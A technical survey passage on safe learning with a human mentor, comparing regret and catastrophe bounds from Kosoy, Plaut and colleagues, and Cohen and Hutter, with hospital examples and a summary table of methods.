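Here ηN is the loss from dropping the true hypothesis. t measures the loss from a recoverable mistake, and t/b is the resulting loss from starting blocks in bad states. The square root is the loss from following the wrong hypothesis. Kosoy bounds this loss by the information gained, much as Russo and Van Roy do. The remaining expression is the loss from letting a mediocre mentor act.

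If η shrinks as T^(−1/4) and b grows as T^(1/4), each part shrinks as T^(−1/4). Total regret is then of order T^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). For T = 10,000, these rates give a total regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations, ignoring all other factors.

Those other factors are large. A bound that holds for every hypothesis, rather than on average over them, grows roughly as N^(3/2), so doubling the number of hypotheses N nearly triples the bound. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 20% and t = 1, the bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 32 million steps, even ignoring its constant. A realistic model of a hospital would need far more than ten hypotheses, which would make updating the posterior impractical.

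### When a catastrophe is already approaching

Kosoy's condition that the mentor never lowers long-run prospects fails if doing nothing is also dangerous. Suppose an infection has a 1% chance of killing the patient each hour until the patient gets the right treatment. Any delay lowers the patient's long-run prospects, so a mentor who meets the condition must already know the cure.

In *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017), Kosoy relaxes the condition by dividing states into safe ones and dangerous ones, in which a catastrophe is impending. The mentor must avoid all long-run losses in safe states, but its actions in dangerous states may lose value at a limited rate. The regret bound depends on this rate and on how long the best policy would take to end the danger.

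The learner may then succeed where the mentor would almost certainly fail. If the mentor alone would need 500 hours to find the cure, the patient has a 0.7% chance of surviving. If the learner works out the cure after watching the mentor for ten hours and takes five more to apply it, the chance is 86%.

### Limiting the total chance of catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes no prior over environments. In each round the learner sees an input, such as a patient's measurements, and either acts or asks the mentor, who then chooses the action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe occurs, not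 how likely it was.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's, and the aim is for it to approach zero as T grows. A falling average is not enough, because a learner that adds a 1/√T risk of catastrophe in each round also has average regret, in the usual sense, that approaches zero. Over 10,000 rounds, that risk is 1% per round, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

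To act without asking the mentor, the learner has to transfer knowledge between similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the learner copies what the mentor did for another input, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's choice for the current input by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The learner does not need to know L.

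Plaut and colleagues prove that, under this assumption alone, the worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of queries grows more slowly than T. A learner that doesn't keep asking the mentor at a steady rate will therefore, in some environments, almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other is safe at the section's edges but carries a small risk in between. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so asking the mentor in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.0025%, but together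 they make a catastrophe more than 99.99% likely.

With too few sections, the learner can ask the mentor in every one, and with as many sections as rounds, each mistake does so little harm that the total risk stays moderate.

### When asking less and less often is enough

The counterexample works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result when the policy belongs to a known class that a learner could learn if there were no catastrophes. They give two versions of this condition.

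One version requires a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. If the class consists of rules that treat patients whose blood reading is below some threshold, the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule can treat the patient with the higher of two readings and refuse the one with the lower. This version also requires that the inputs are not too concentrated in any small range.

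In the other version, an opponent can choose the inputs, but the Littlestone dimension must be finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on even the best learner. It is infinite for threshold rules, because the opponent can always pick a reading in the range where the threshold might still lie.

The algorithm for this setting combines Hedge with a check on each proposed action. Hedge is a standard method that gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight when the policy's action differs from the mentor's. In a random share of rounds, the learner asks the mentor what to do and uses the answer to update the weights. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and takes the proposed action only if it has seen the mentor take that action for a sufficiently similar input. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

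Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the damage from each one. With n measurements per patient, the number of mistakes is roughly of order T^(1/(2n+1)), and each adds a risk of order T^(−2/(2n+1)). The total extra risk is therefore of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million patients, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

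| Measurements per patient | Extra chance of catastrophe | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 251,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |

With ten measurements, the learner asks about most patients and still has only a weak guarantee. Including the logarithm of T would raise even the 1% to about 14%. The result is therefore mainly a proof of principle. It shows that if a mentor's policy is learnable when mistakes are harmless, it is also learnable when mistakes can be catastrophic, given local generalization and enough time.

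### Earning reward in irreversible environments

The model above does not reward the learner for being useful, so a learner can avoid catastrophe without doing well. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to MDPs with infinitely many states, no resets and possibly irreversible actions. They measure regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when both start in the same state. If the learner enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, every later loss counts toward its regret.

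The method starts from any suitable algorithm that would learn the mentor's policy if it saw the mentor's choice in every round. It lets the algorithm ask the mentor only at random intervals and adds the similarity check. The resulting learner limits the total damage to order T^(−1/(2n+2)).

The same algorithm also achieves high reward. The learner never observes payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The limit on damage therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof chooses a definition based on the probabilities of moving to particular states, which relates the states the learner visits to those the mentor would have visited. If a total deviation of T^(−1/(2n+2)) can affect the reward in all T rounds, the regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With one measurement (n = 1) this is T^(3/4), the same power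 as in Kosoy's bound. With ten measurements it is T^(21/22), or about 534,000 over a million rounds.

Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier papers that use outside help to bound regret on reward in such environments, one of them Kosoy's. Both assume a finite number of states, so a learner can eventually ask about every one. With infinitely many states, a learner may never see the same state twice, so it has to rely on what it has learned about similar states.

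### A learner that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020) return to general environments and a Bayesian prior in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their learner selects world models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest.

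Pessimism discourages exploration, so this learner also relies on a mentor. It draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the reward the mentor would earn. It asks the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. As with Mentee, the learner's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of asking approaches zero.

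Unlike Mentee, this learner also has a guarantee for the times when it acts alone. For any event E that a computer can recognise within set limits on time and memory, the probability that the learner is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. The number c compares this with the prior probability of an altered copy of the true model, in which E makes every later reward zero. Until E happens, the two models predict the same data, so no evidence can rule out the copy. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the learner considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner avoids it or asks the mentor.

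The designers do not have to describe the event or know that it is dangerous. But β may have to be extremely high. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. A long initial period in which the mentor makes every decision could raise w to 50%, and a β of 99.9995% would then be enough. A more complicated event may have a much smaller c, so a β high enough to prevent one kind of disaster may be too low to prevent another.

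The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner will also avoid curing a disease in a new way. The learner can still improve on the mentor by using familiar actions better. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two harmless actions, the learner comes to favour the more rewarding one. Cohen and Hutter do not show how quickly it learns, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple classes of models.

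| Method | What the learner needs to know | What the mentor must do | Guarantee | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | N hypotheses, one of them true, about a finite MDP and the mentor | Never lower long-run value, and sometimes act optimally | Regret against the best policy of order T^(3/4) | Of order T^(1/4) |
| Mentee, by Cohen and colleagues | A finite-entropy prior that includes the truth | Follow a policy covered by the prior | Eventually at least the mentor's value | Probability approaches zero |
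| Cohen and Hutter | A prior that includes the truth | Follow a policy covered by the prior | The same, and probably never the first to cause a given event | Probability approaches zero |
| Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe | A learnable class of policies and which inputs are similar | Follow a policy in the class | Extra chance of catastrophe of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) | Of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
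| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible MDPs | The same | The same | Regret against the mentor of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Grow more slowly than T |

### Mentors who err, are absent or miss the danger

A fallible mentor can be better than none. If the mentor in the two-state example picks the wrong treatment 10% of the time, asking once gives an expected regret of 800, compared with 4,000 for guessing. But most of the guarantees are only as good as the mentor. Even a mentor who seldom errs will probably cause a catastrophe in a long enough run, and the learner that Plaut and colleagues propose may do equally badly. They argue that it may be better to avoid applications for which no nearly perfect mentor exists.

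If the mentor mistakenly takes a dangerous action once and no harm follows, Kosoy's learner may then take that action routinely. The learner assumes that the mentor never takes an action that is a trap, so it rules out every hypothesis under which this action is one.

All these theorems also assume that the mentor answers whenever the learner asks. A doctor supervising a slow treatment may be able to, but a backup driver may have less than a second to respond. A learner whose mentor may not answer in time needs a safe way to wait, such as the harmless abstention that Liaw and Plaut assume. Even when there is time to answer each query, one mentor may be unable to answer 100,000 of them.

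The mentor may also fail to recognise a danger. Cohen and colleagues observe that people often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and would never occur to them, so they might approve it if the learner proposed it. Asking the mentor to demonstrate is therefore safer than asking for permission. For a mentor who does recognise dangerous actions, Cohen and colleagues prefer a simple veto, which interferes less with an otherwise successful learner.

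Demonstrations have a similar weakness if the learner reaches situations the mentor would never have entered. A doctor who has always avoided a certain combination of drugs may not know how to treat a patient who has already received it. Kosoy's condition nevertheless requires the mentor to avoid traps in every state, including those no mentor has seen.
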